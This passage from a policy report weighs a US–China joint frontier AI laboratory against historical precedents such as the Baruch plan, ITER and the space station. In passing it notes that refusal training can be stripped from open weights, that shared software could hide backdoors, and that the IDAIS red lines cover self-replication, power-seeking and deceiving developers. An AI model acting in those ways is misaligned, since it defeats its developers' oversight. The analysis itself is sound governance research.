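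Only part of the $725 billion pays for frontier training. The companies also build data centres to run finished models, to rent out to customers and to keep their older services going. A laboratory that only trained models could spend much less than any of them. But Petropoulos and colleagues set aside about €25 billion for data centres over three years, about a twentieth of what each of the four companies would spend on average over the same period at the 2026 rate. They hope that better research can make up for part of the difference.

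The growth in the companies' spending is as much of a problem as the amount. The four companies planned to spend 77% more in 2026 than they did in 2025. If that growth lasted two more years, a laboratory that began by matching one company's spending and kept its budget fixed would end up with less than a third of what the company spends. CERN's members commit money for at least seven years, which suits a particle accelerator but would leave an AI laboratory far behind unless its budget rose automatically.

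Belfield thought high costs would favour a public project. He expected a training run in 2030 to use tens of millions of top chips and require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, which only the very richest companies could afford. Those companies have kept paying so far, but if investors lost patience, a government offer to share the cost would be much more attractive.

### Investors, secrets and staff

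Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic wants to tell investors its potential market is worth $30 trillion, and that the company has had two profitable quarters in a row. Those investors would be paying for future profits. If the company then gave its best model to a Chinese competitor, those profits and the share price would probably fall, which would also hurt the many employees who own shares.

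American directors usually have wide freedom to decide what is good for their company. Directors of OpenAI and Anthropic have somewhat more, because both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. So a board could defend joining a laboratory that made AI safer, but would find it harder to defend giving away the company's main product. Big customers could also object. A bank that has built its systems on one company's model will want to know whether engineers in another country can study that model.

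The law protects trade secrets only while their owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. An American company can share a training method under a confidentiality agreement without losing this protection. But if a former colleague used the method in Shanghai, the company would probably have to sue in a Chinese court.

Staff protests have stopped projects before. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and the company let the contract lapse. The same year, employees protested against Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and Google ended that too. A joint laboratory could provoke both employees who won't work for an army and those who won't work with the Chinese government. The engineers at the National Security Agency show that some now accept government work, but they were working for their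 own country.

### Competition law

American law allows competitors to do research together. A 1984 statute tells courts to weigh the benefits of a joint research venture against the harm, and spares ventures that register from paying triple antitrust damages. Congress extended the statute to joint production in 1993, but only if the main production facilities are in the United States and any foreign partner's home country treats American companies fairly under its own competition law. If a court decided that training a model for sale was production, a laboratory in Geneva would lose that protection.

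An agreement to slow down is much riskier. If competitors agree to release fewer products or to release them later, courts usually condemn the agreement as a limit on output, whatever the motive. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids led to unsafe buildings. An AI company could expect a similar ruling if it argued that a slower race is safer.

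The US government can solve this competition-law problem if it wants to. Congress could pass an exemption, or a regulator could impose the slowdown, so the companies would be obeying an order instead of making a deal. The Defense Production Act also lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and it gives members a legal defence against competition lawsuits. The government used the act to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic, but using it for a slowdown agreed with China would be harder to justify.

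Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's wish for an exemption "a ruse". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that expensive rules would crush new companies and protect Anthropic. It adds that METR, which tests frontier models and which Amodei suggests as an evaluator, has received money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic, although METR says it takes no money from AI companies.

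The critics are right that a slowdown benefits whoever is ahead. The danger may still be real, but this conflict of interest is a good reason to have a public body decide how fast development should go. A joint laboratory with a monopoly would make the worry worse, because customers everywhere would depend on one supplier. Goldstein and Salib's laboratory would let other developers compete, so it should be easier to defend.

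### The Chinese companies

Chinese developers have fewer chips and smaller budgets, so a shared laboratory would give them more than it would give an American company. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. That is about $18 billion a year, roughly a tenth of what the four American companies planned to spend on average in 2026, though Alibaba has since said it will spend more. DeepSeek began with money from its founder's hedge fund. Zhipu and MiniMax sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so they too now answer to public investors.

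Publishing weights suits companies that can't get enough chips to serve the whole world, because others can run the models on their own machines. The companies gain users and a reputation, and Alibaba can also sell those users cloud computing. These companies would therefore give up less than their American partners by sharing weights inside a laboratory, but more if the laboratory kept its weights secret, since they could no longer offer customers their best model for free.

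American companies don't all take the same position on openness. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic did not sign an industry letter in favour of it. Willison reports on his blog that in its own response Anthropic repeated its warnings about authoritarian governments and called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, but denied ever having wanted a ban on open-weight models. A Chinese company looking for an American partner would probably find one more easily among the letter's signatories.

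The Chinese state can influence its companies without buying them. State funds hold stakes of about 1% in units of ByteDance and Alibaba, with special rights such as a board seat, and local governments have invested in Zhipu. Officials can also hold up deals, as they did with Meta's deal for Manus. A Chinese developer could hardly refuse to join a joint laboratory if Beijing decided to found one, and no American offer would bring the developer in if Beijing was opposed.

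This doesn't make the companies branches of the government. DeepSeek's founder used his own money to fund research rather than chase quick profits, and Chinese developers compete hard on price. But China's intelligence law would worry an American partner, and the June order on Anthropic's models would worry a Chinese one.

### Have the companies agreed to any limits?

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The number of signers later passed 1,300. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, notes that the signers include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic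 endorsed the text.

Fortune (2026) explains that the signers want to be able to slow down if it becomes necessary, but they aren't asking any company to do so now. They also acknowledge that no single laboratory can realistically drop out of the race, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped with the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

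Amodei went further in September, writing that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. He wants to gain a year or two for safety work, in three steps. First, outside evaluators would get the same kind of access as employees to check whether a company keeps its safety promises. Second, companies in democracies would agree on standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and they can verify compliance.

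Anthropic promised to take only the first step by itself. According to Alberto's blog post *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman promised the same for OpenAI. This could matter for a joint laboratory because companies would get used to having outsiders watch them train a model. But both governments would have to trust the evaluators, and Amodei has offered nothing close to allowing a Chinese evaluator inside Anthropic.

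The White House followed on 29 September with a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", signed by Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. It is also to hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The companies have no common auditor or test, although they will meet to work on standards, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

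The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as telling companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves. A company that ignored the accord would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

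| Statement | What it commits anyone to | What it offers on China |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier", July | Nothing binding | Support for an international effort to build tools for pacing |
| Amodei's essay, September | Outside evaluators at Anthropic, matched by OpenAI | Coordination between governments, if they can verify it |
| White House accord, September | Voluntary controls, an auditor and a board committee at each company | Nothing in its four layers of oversight |

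The companies may be sincere, since they asked for outside checks that could embarrass them, and two rivals accepted the same one. Karpf replies that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and that a company preparing to sell shares shouldn't regulate itself. The Fudan article makes a similar point about the timing of Anthropic's earlier call, in June, for a slowdown. A better test of sincerity would be whether a company accepts a limit that makes it lose a lead, and none of these three statements requires that.

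China's Global Times attacked Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect an American monopoly, according to Alberto. This suspicion had some basis. Amodei wants any slowdown to keep the United States ahead, and he supports limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

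None of the three statements includes an offer to pool models with Chinese developers, and Anthropic's other policies are at odds with doing so. Chhabra (2025), who leads Anthropic's national security policy, told a Senate committee that the company barred users in China and companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese entities. In May 2026, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) called it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. Another company may have made an offer in private, and OpenAI, Google and Meta may be more flexible than Anthropic. For now, frontier work flows mostly from China to the United States, since American companies can download many of the best Chinese models without having to share anything in return.

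## What happened when rival states tried to build sensitive technology together?

Rival states have planned or run joint projects in nuclear energy, fusion and space, and people who propose a US–China AI laboratory often cite them. Their usefulness as precedents depends on whether both rivals were members, whether the work could decide a war, what the members shared, who could veto a decision, and whether private companies owned the technology.

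The plan most like a laboratory with a monopoly on frontier AI dates from 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. The US government offered to hand the technology to an international authority, but the Soviet Union refused the terms.

### The American plan of 1946

Five consultants to the State Department, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wrote the original plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). It is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, who led the government committee that supervised it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, which studies the episode for lessons about AI and similar technologies, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) consider the report the most detailed plan for international control that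 anyone in the United States produced.

The consultants did not believe inspections alone could keep countries from cheating. They proposed a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own the world's uranium and other raw materials for nuclear fuel. It would also do all the work that had a military use, from mining to weapons research. Countries could still build power stations, under licence and with fuel from the Authority. The United States would hand over its factories in stages and give up its bombs in the last stage, though the consultants left open whether the UN would keep the bombs or destroy them.

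The Authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would have all of them if the Authority collapsed. Goldstein and Salib's equal split of the compute has a similar purpose.

The plan also relied on *denaturing*, which meant mixing another isotope into nuclear fuel. The consultants hoped this would make the fuel unfit for bombs but leave it usable in power stations. Other scientists soon objected, as did General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, and the method never worked as hoped. AI developers attempt something similar when they train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. A joint laboratory that gave members the weights for peaceful purposes would therefore have no technical way to prevent other uses.

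### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to represent the United States in the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Zaidi and Dafoe write that Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants. He presented his own version of their plan on 14 June 1946.

Baruch's version was friendlier to business. The consultants had wanted the Authority to do all the mining and refining, but Baruch left much of it to private companies. In his speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he promised to interfere as little as possible with existing private and corporate arrangements.

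The more contentious change concerned punishment. The consultants had relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate penalties, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" and said that no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to shield a violator. He argued that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret, which would leave no time for long discussion. With AI there might be no warning at all, because a government that seized a data centre and extracted a model's weights could use the model the same day.

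Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto was the wrong issue for Baruch to fight over. If a great power broke the treaty, cooperation at the UN would collapse anyway, and the other countries could respond as they liked, with or without a vote. But Baruch had stressed the veto so much in public that he had little room to compromise. His critics' argument also applies to an AI laboratory. A majority on its board could condemn a nuclear-armed member for keeping the model to itself, but could not force that member to hand it back.

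### Who would go first?

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a draft treaty banning atomic weapons. Countries would have three months to destroy their stocks and six to pass laws punishing violations, according to the press report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (National Library of New Zealand). The Security Council would oversee the agreement, and its permanent members would keep their veto. In July Gromyko told a private meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control (N.Z. Press Association, *Atomic Energy Control*).

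Each government refused the other's first step:

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First | The Authority surveys uranium supplies, including Soviet ones | All countries ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks |
| Later | The Authority takes over dangerous plants | The countries organise the exchange of information and supervision |
| When the United States loses its bombs | After the controls work | Within three months |
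| Who is exposed in the meantime | The Soviet Union | The United States |

Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, wrote that Moscow had only two things to bargain with: American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. Under Baruch's plan, Moscow would reveal both at the start, and Washington could then decide whether to proceed. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. A survey of Soviet uranium mines and laboratories would also have given the United States a list of bombing targets.

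The Soviet sequence was no fairer, because the United States would have had to destroy all its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. OSTI's *international control*, part of the US Energy Department's history, explains that with American troops going home and a large Soviet army still in Europe, the United States would not give up its deterrent without controls.

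The consultants had also left the American bombs until last and had set no date for the United States to stop making more, so the blame is not Baruch's alone. They knew that sharing was risky for Washington too. In a passage reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they admitted that any plan of international control would probably end the American monopoly sooner, because the Authority would need American knowledge, though they thought the monopoly would end in any case.

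An AI laboratory could easily get stuck at the same point. Washington might want to inspect Chinese data centres before it sends chips, while Beijing might want the chips before it admits inspectors who could tell the Americans how far behind China is. Splitting the exchange into smaller steps would reduce what each side risks at once, but it would not help with a step that is hard to divide, such as showing the other side how to train the best model.

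### Ten votes to none

On 30 December 1946, at Lake Success, near New York, the commission voted 10-0 for a report built on Baruch's principles, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported the vote for the New York Herald Tribune as a triumph for the United States. Kihss considered the veto over punishments the only major disagreement left. Gromyko had even accepted that inspectors could make day-to-day decisions by majority vote.

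The victory achieved little because the commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union did have a veto. In March 1947 the Council sent the problem back to the commission. In its third and final report, in May 1948, the commission admitted a stalemate. The talks stopped in November 1949 (Wu, 1972, *The Baruch Plan*), after the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb.

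Kihss was probably wrong about how much the two sides agreed on. Neither had changed its position on the order of steps in the six months since Baruch's speech, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The United States had won over nine other governments, most of which had no atomic programme to give up, but had made no progress with the Soviet Union, whose agreement it needed.

### Was the plan ever sincere or feasible?

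Zaidi and Dafoe think that some influential Americans seriously considered giving up the US nuclear monopoly, which makes the episode unusual. But support was shallow, as officials disagreed about what they were offering and some backed international control only if the United States did not have to make any real compromise. By mid-1946 the administration had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. One historian argues that Baruch designed his plan as propaganda from the start, though Zaidi and Dafoe mention vanity, caution and a wish to protect private industry as other possible motives.

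The United States overestimated how long its atomic monopoly would last, which made the monopoly look more valuable than it was. In 1944 two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. An American war plan nevertheless assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. In 1948 Groves likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb the next year. A government has much less reason to trade away its lead if it expects to keep it for a decade than if it expects to lose it in three years.

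The evidence on the Soviet side is thinner, but it supports the same conclusion. Stalin started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. Cables that historians later found in his papers show that on 9 November 1946 he approved an offer of permanent international inspection, after Molotov, his foreign minister, reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet plan for lacking it. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which presents the cables, argues that the Soviet position had looked weak in public and that Stalin needed a coherent alternative whether or not he wanted an agreement. The offer could also be read as a late move towards agreement, but Gromyko said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb.

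Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure *overdetermined*, meaning that several causes would each have been enough to produce it. Even sincere leaders would have had trouble with inspection, because checks thorough enough for Washington would probably have seemed like a mortal danger to Moscow. Moscow also distrusted the proposed Authority because the United States and its friends dominated the UN. A physicist who advised the Soviet delegation thought that any such body would probably be American in practice. Many officials in Washington would similarly suspect today that an AI organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai would be Chinese in practice.

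Zaidi and Dafoe list circumstances that might have produced a deal, including military parity, a Soviet Union willing to be the junior partner, and leaders far more afraid of an arms race. None of these was close to being met in 1946. Parity is the most interesting for AI, because two equal powers can make equal concessions at the same time. The United States and China are closer to parity than the United States and the Soviet Union were in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb.

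### CERN and Intelsat left the main rival out

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954. The only communist founder was Yugoslavia, which had broken with Moscow. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union joined, so CERN was not a joint project between Cold War rivals. The Soviet Union and its allies, including China, opened their own laboratory at Dubna, north of Moscow, in 1956. From the 1960s, physicists from each laboratory worked on the other's machines, so they were able to cooperate without belonging to the same institution.

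CERN does basic physics on machines that no member could easily afford alone. Its convention forbids military work and requires CERN to make its results public, so members have few secrets to quarrel over. Each country has one vote in the council, and most decisions need only a simple majority (Chatham House). Governments can accept being outvoted about a particle accelerator because it doesn't endanger them.

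Chatham House, a research institute in London, argues that this structure also gives some protection against the actions of individual states. It cites the CERN council's decision to suspend Russia's observer status in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. That decision could also be read as a sign that politics does influence the laboratory, and CERN later let its cooperation agreement with Russia expire.

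Intelsat, the satellite organisation that Forethought takes as a model for governing AGI, began in 1964 under American leadership. Comsat, an American company with private shareholders, managed the system and at first held about 61% of it. The Soviet Union stayed out. It had little international telephone traffic, so it would have had almost no say once votes came to depend on use. In 1971 it founded a rival organisation, Intersputnik, with its allies.

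Intelsat did well without the Soviet Union because customers mainly wanted to reach countries that were already members. Members got telephone and television links, and companies built the satellites under contract. The United States kept much of the technology to itself. In the 1960s it limited the help it gave countries that wanted their own communications satellites outside Intelsat. In the 1970s it agreed to launch Symphonie, a Franco-German satellite, only if the satellite would not compete commercially. That experience strengthened the case for Europe to build its own rocket, Ariane, which later took much of the commercial launch market.

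China joined Intelsat in 1977 and Moscow in 1991, long after the Americans had set up the system. Forethought would similarly let China join an AGI project after its founding. But joining Intelsat late meant losing only some influence over telephone links, whereas the founders of an AGI project might no longer need China by the time it wanted to join.

### ITER has all three powers, and it is very late

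Of these projects, only ITER includes the United States, Russia and China. At their first summit, in 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to cooperate on fusion. ITER is meant to produce more heat from fusing hydrogen than it takes to heat the fuel. The two governments still had thousands of warheads aimed at each other. But both already had hydrogen bombs, so a fusion reactor would not change the military balance, and useful electricity from fusion was decades away.

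The United States left the ITER fusion project in 1998, after Congress cut off funding. The other members redesigned the reactor to cost about half as much and carried on. The United States announced its return in 2003, the year China joined the negotiations. The seven members, counting the European Union as one, signed the present agreement in 2006. An AI laboratory could hardly wait five years for a member to come back, because at the rate Ho and colleagues cite, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance would fall about 300-fold in that time.

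Members contribute mostly by having their own industries build parts of the machine and ship them to France, and all members get access to the knowledge the project produces. Several countries make the same kind of part so that they all gain the experience. This suits governments, which can spend the money at home, but it makes the engineering harder. Europe and South Korea each built sections of the large steel chamber that will hold the fuel, and in 2022 the project had to plan repairs because some of the surfaces to be welded were not the right shape.

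In 2006 ITER's members expected to switch the machine on in 2016. Under the schedule announced in 2024, research begins in 2034, nearly half a century after the summit. Some of the delay comes from the difficulty of building the first machine of its kind, and some from needing seven members to agree on the budget.

ITER has been better at keeping its members. Russia delivered a huge ring-shaped magnet in early 2023, a year into the war in Ukraine, because nobody else had made one and Russia wanted to stay in the project. The agreement also discourages leaving. A member other than the host could give notice only after ten years, and it would still owe its share of the construction cost.

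In-kind contributions would work less well for AI. If China sent half the engineers and the United States sent the chips, either could withdraw its contribution at once. Chips and engineers can also go straight to a competitor, unlike a magnet, which is useful only in the machine it was made for.

### Russia in the space station, China outside it

The United States invited Russia to join its planned space station in 1993. Russia had long experience of keeping crews in orbit but little money. Washington also wanted to give Russian rocket engineers civilian work so that they would not sell their skills to countries such as Iran. Moscow agreed to limit its missile-related exports in return for closer cooperation. Russia was then weak enough to accept American leadership, one of the circumstances that Zaidi and Dafoe think might have made a deal possible in 1946.

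The United States and Russia made themselves dependent on each other to run the International Space Station. The American side supplies most of the electricity, and the Russian side does most of the work of keeping the station in orbit. Between 2011, when NASA retired the space shuttle, and 2020, American astronauts could reach the station only on Russian spacecraft. Russia raised the price of seats but never ended the arrangement. Cooperation continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and after it began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

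The station is the best evidence that rivals can keep a joint project going through a serious conflict. But neither side's military depended on it. The partners shared the station's structure and connections, but kept their rocket and military satellite technology to themselves. If one side had walked out, both would have lost an expensive laboratory and gained nothing.

China was not among the 15 countries that signed the International Space Station agreement in 1998. American distrust of China grew the next year, when a congressional committee reported that American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets while investigating failed launches. The companies wanted to find out why their satellites were lost, but their engineers could not do that properly without explaining to the Chinese what had gone wrong. Critics of joint AI safety work worry about the same kind of leak.

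Since 2011, Congress has included the Wolf Amendment in NASA's yearly funding. It bars NASA from spending money on bilateral work with the Chinese government or Chinese-owned companies unless a law specifically allows it or NASA certifies in advance, after consulting the FBI, that the work meets certain conditions. The main conditions are that the work will not give China technology or data that matter to American security or the economy, and that it will not knowingly involve officials whom the United States has found to have taken a direct part in human rights violations.

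Congress could copy the amendment and end American funding for a joint AI laboratory with a few lines in a spending bill, even if the president had signed an agreement and waived every export rule. The existing amendment does not cover work among several countries, and it would apply to an AI laboratory only if NASA took part. It also does not explain China's absence from the station, because it came 13 years after the station agreement.

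China built its own space station, Tiangong, and has kept crews there continuously since 2022. Exclusion probably made the Chinese programme more expensive and may have slowed it. It also removed most of China's reason to accept a junior role in someone else's station.

### Measuring each other's bombs

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear weapons technology without building anything together. They had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The United States had not ratified it, partly because American officials did not trust estimates from distant earthquake sensors and suspected that some Soviet tests exceeded the limit.

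In the Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure one nuclear explosion at close range. American scientists took their equipment to the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, and a Soviet team went to Nevada. The Americans measured the blast with a cable in a hole near the bomb. As the shock wave spread through the rock, it crushed the cable from one end, and the speed of the crushing showed how strong the blast was. The teams compared the results with readings from earthquake sensors.

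Equipment so close to a bomb might pick up signals that revealed its design. The rules that the two governments agreed on in 1990 therefore allowed safeguards to stop the visitors' instruments from recording more than necessary. Both countries then ratified the treaty, which entered into force that December. The Soviet Union had held its last test two months earlier, so American teams never used their new rights there.

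The experiment worked because both sides wanted to answer one narrow question and could do so without seeing inside the bomb. They also had a treaty text to attach the result to. AI verification has no agreed equivalent of the treaty's 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, though a cap on training compute could serve as one.

### How the cases compare

| Project | Were the rivals both members? | Could the work decide a war? | What did members share? | Who could veto? | Did private firms own the technology? | Result |
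|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic plan, 1946 | Yes, if adopted | Yes | Raw materials, plants and know-how | No one on punishments, under Baruch's terms | Hardly | Never adopted |
| CERN, 1954 | No | No | Machines and published results | No single member on ordinary decisions | No | Still running |
| Intelsat, 1964 | Not at first | No | Satellite links | The US at first, through its large share | Partly | Successful, but with rival systems |
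| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Yes | Yes, but the bombs stayed national | Measurements of two blasts | Either side | No | Helped bring a treaty into force |
| International Space Station, 1998 | US and Russia, not China | No | A station and its running | In practice, either could cripple it | Mostly as contractors | Crewed since 2000 |
| ITER, 2006 | US, Russia and China | No | Parts, designs and results | Any member on the budget | Mostly as suppliers | Unfinished |

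Rivals worked together in the last three projects. In all three, governments controlled the technology, no member had to give up a military capability, and each member could block the decisions it cared about most. At the start of each project, leaders also wanted a visible sign of better relations. All these conditions were present in all three cases, so nobody can tell from those cases which conditions were necessary.

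The sample is also biased, because historians write about projects that governments founded or at least proposed in public, and few people hear about an idea that an official dropped after one meeting. ITER is the only case in the table with both the United States and China as founding signatories, and only the atomic plan would have pooled a technology that could decide a war. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the atomic plan is a single observation, and that one large shock might have changed the outcome. The reasons people distrusted each step of the plan are more informative than its failure.

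A US–China safety laboratory would fit these conditions quite well if it published its results and left the models with their owners. A laboratory that built frontier models would resemble the 1946 plan in what it pooled, and it would lack much of what made ITER and the space station acceptable.

### Where AI differs

Frontier AI moves much faster than any of these projects. The ITER agreement came 21 years after the Geneva summit, and the atomic negotiations lasted more than three years. In AI, a seven-month lead is large. Building may be less of a problem than negotiating. Chatham House points out that chips and servers come in standard units, so a computing centre can grow much faster than a particle accelerator. An AI institution would also need authority to change its technical rules without a new treaty each time, and rivals rarely grant that.

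Private ownership of AI also makes bargaining harder. Governments owned the bombs and the main nuclear plants in 1946, so Truman could offer them to the UN without first buying them. Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications, where states were much more involved in development. Telecommunications only partly fits this contrast, because Comsat had private shareholders. Comsat shows that a government can bring a company into an international body when it creates the company for that purpose, but OpenAI and Google already exist and have their own goals.

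AI is far easier to copy than the atomic bomb was. The US government published a technical account of its bomb project in August 1945, and Soviet engineers found it useful, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors and factories. A country that steals an AI model needs only chips to run it. This makes an early exchange more dangerous for the country in the lead, but refusing to share also protects that country less, since its rival may get the model anyway.

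A country that gave up atomic weapons in 1946 would have lost little money. Fusion plants had no customers when ITER began, and the International Space Station's partners never expected it to pay for itself. Frontier AI models, by contrast, already earn their owners tens of billions of dollars a year. Each member of a joint AI laboratory would therefore want to know from the first day who may sell the results, a question ITER's founders could mostly leave to later generations.

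Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that relations between the great powers were less zero-sum than in the 1940s and that AI research was comparatively open. Both claims are weaker now. Their point about military value has held up better. Once a country can answer any nuclear attack with one of its own, more bombs add little to its security, so two rivals can reach a level where both have enough. AI has no obvious equivalent. If the United States and China shared a model equally today, each could still gain from having a better one next year, and they would have to decide again whether to share.

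## Would a narrower task or a smaller membership get further?

If Washington and Beijing won't accept a joint frontier laboratory, they could create an institution with a narrower task, such as safety research. This would require less of both countries but do little about the race between them. Alternatively, a group of governments could build frontier models without China, or without either power. This would keep the original task, but the project would have no control over what the excluded countries do.

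### What could rivals safely share?

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, ask four questions about any joint safety work:

- Would it advance the most powerful AI in the world, including its harmful abilities?
- Would it help a rival catch up or get ahead?
- Would it expose other secrets, such as weak points in a country's computer networks?
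- Would it give a partner an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software?

They apply these questions to four areas. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as rules for reporting incidents, and infrastructure means shared computers and research software. The other two areas are evaluations, which test what a model can do, and tools for verification.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere? | Helps a rival? | Exposes other secrets? | Allows harm? |
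|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Mostly unlikely | Avoidable if it checks only agreed facts | Yes, if it needs details of chips or data centres | A partner could build in a way to fake compliance |
| Protocols | Unlikely | Hardly | Avoidable by leaving out sensitive topics | Not directly, but states may bend standards in their favour |
| Infrastructure | Possibly, though perhaps not much | Possibly, though partners might notice | Depends on what they share | Yes, through misuse or backdoors |
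| Evaluations | Not directly | Yes, if they share ways to draw out a model's abilities | Yes for cyberattacks, no for biased answers | Little for shared test questions, more for joint testing |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that it is easier to cooperate on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. This is the judgement of 22 authors, who chose not to assess the benefits of cooperating, so an easier area may still not be worth much effort.

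Incident reports probably reveal the least, because a government can describe the harm without describing the model. Public databases draw on news articles, which miss incidents that companies don't disclose. Finke cites a count of 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. If the two governments agreed on a definition of an incident, they could at least compare their own counts, and their official warning channel would be easier to run. But a report that leaves out how the model failed won't help other developers prevent the same failure.

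Sharing test methods reveals more, and how much more depends on the method. Two governments can agree that developers should test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and agree on what result is too dangerous for release, without showing each other a model. Explaining how to get the best performance out of a model during a test is riskier, because the same techniques can improve models outside the test. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. Someone who wants a model to have a dangerous ability could also use a precise test of that ability to train it.

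Verification tools may require each side to explain its chips and data centres. Developing the tools jointly would give both sides more reason to trust them. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly over each other's territory using only certified sensors of a fixed resolution. An AI equivalent might report only how much computation a cluster had done. The partners could publish the design and pay outsiders to find flaws, which would make backdoors harder to hide.

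Such work can begin without trust, although Xiao says Chinese diplomacy often wants trust first. Dong, also from Tsinghua University, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that this order is wrong. Dong points out that the Cold War powers used seismic sensors, satellites and inspections because they did not trust each other.

Bucknall and colleagues don't rate joint alignment research separately, but it would probably do badly on their first two questions. One common alignment method, training a model to give the answers that people rate highly, made models safer but also much more useful. An army would want a model that reliably follows instructions as much as a safety researcher would.

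A country can also share a safety method without a joint laboratory. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Likewise, researchers can publish an alignment method. A joint laboratory helps most when research needs a lot of compute or access to a secret model, which are the things governments are least willing to share.

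A small shared cluster might be a reasonable compromise. With about 700 H100s, it would stay under the November export rule's threshold and give researchers a place to test verification tools. It would also be too small to train a serious rival to frontier models, so a partner who misused it would gain little.

### What have the unofficial talks achieved?

American and Chinese researchers already work together often. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest foreign source of co-authors for American research on AI safety, although Americans still write most of their papers without foreign ones.

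The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring senior scientists together to agree on recommendations for governments. Four scientists started them in 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, both of Tsinghua. The participants have met five times:

- Near Oxford in October 2023, they held their first meeting.
- In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on *red lines* that AI systems should not cross, including copying or improving themselves without human control, seeking power and deceiving their developers.
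- In Venice later that year, they proposed that developers prove to their own governments that their systems would not cross such lines. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes further proposals for an international coordinating body, plans for incidents and penalties such as the loss of market access.
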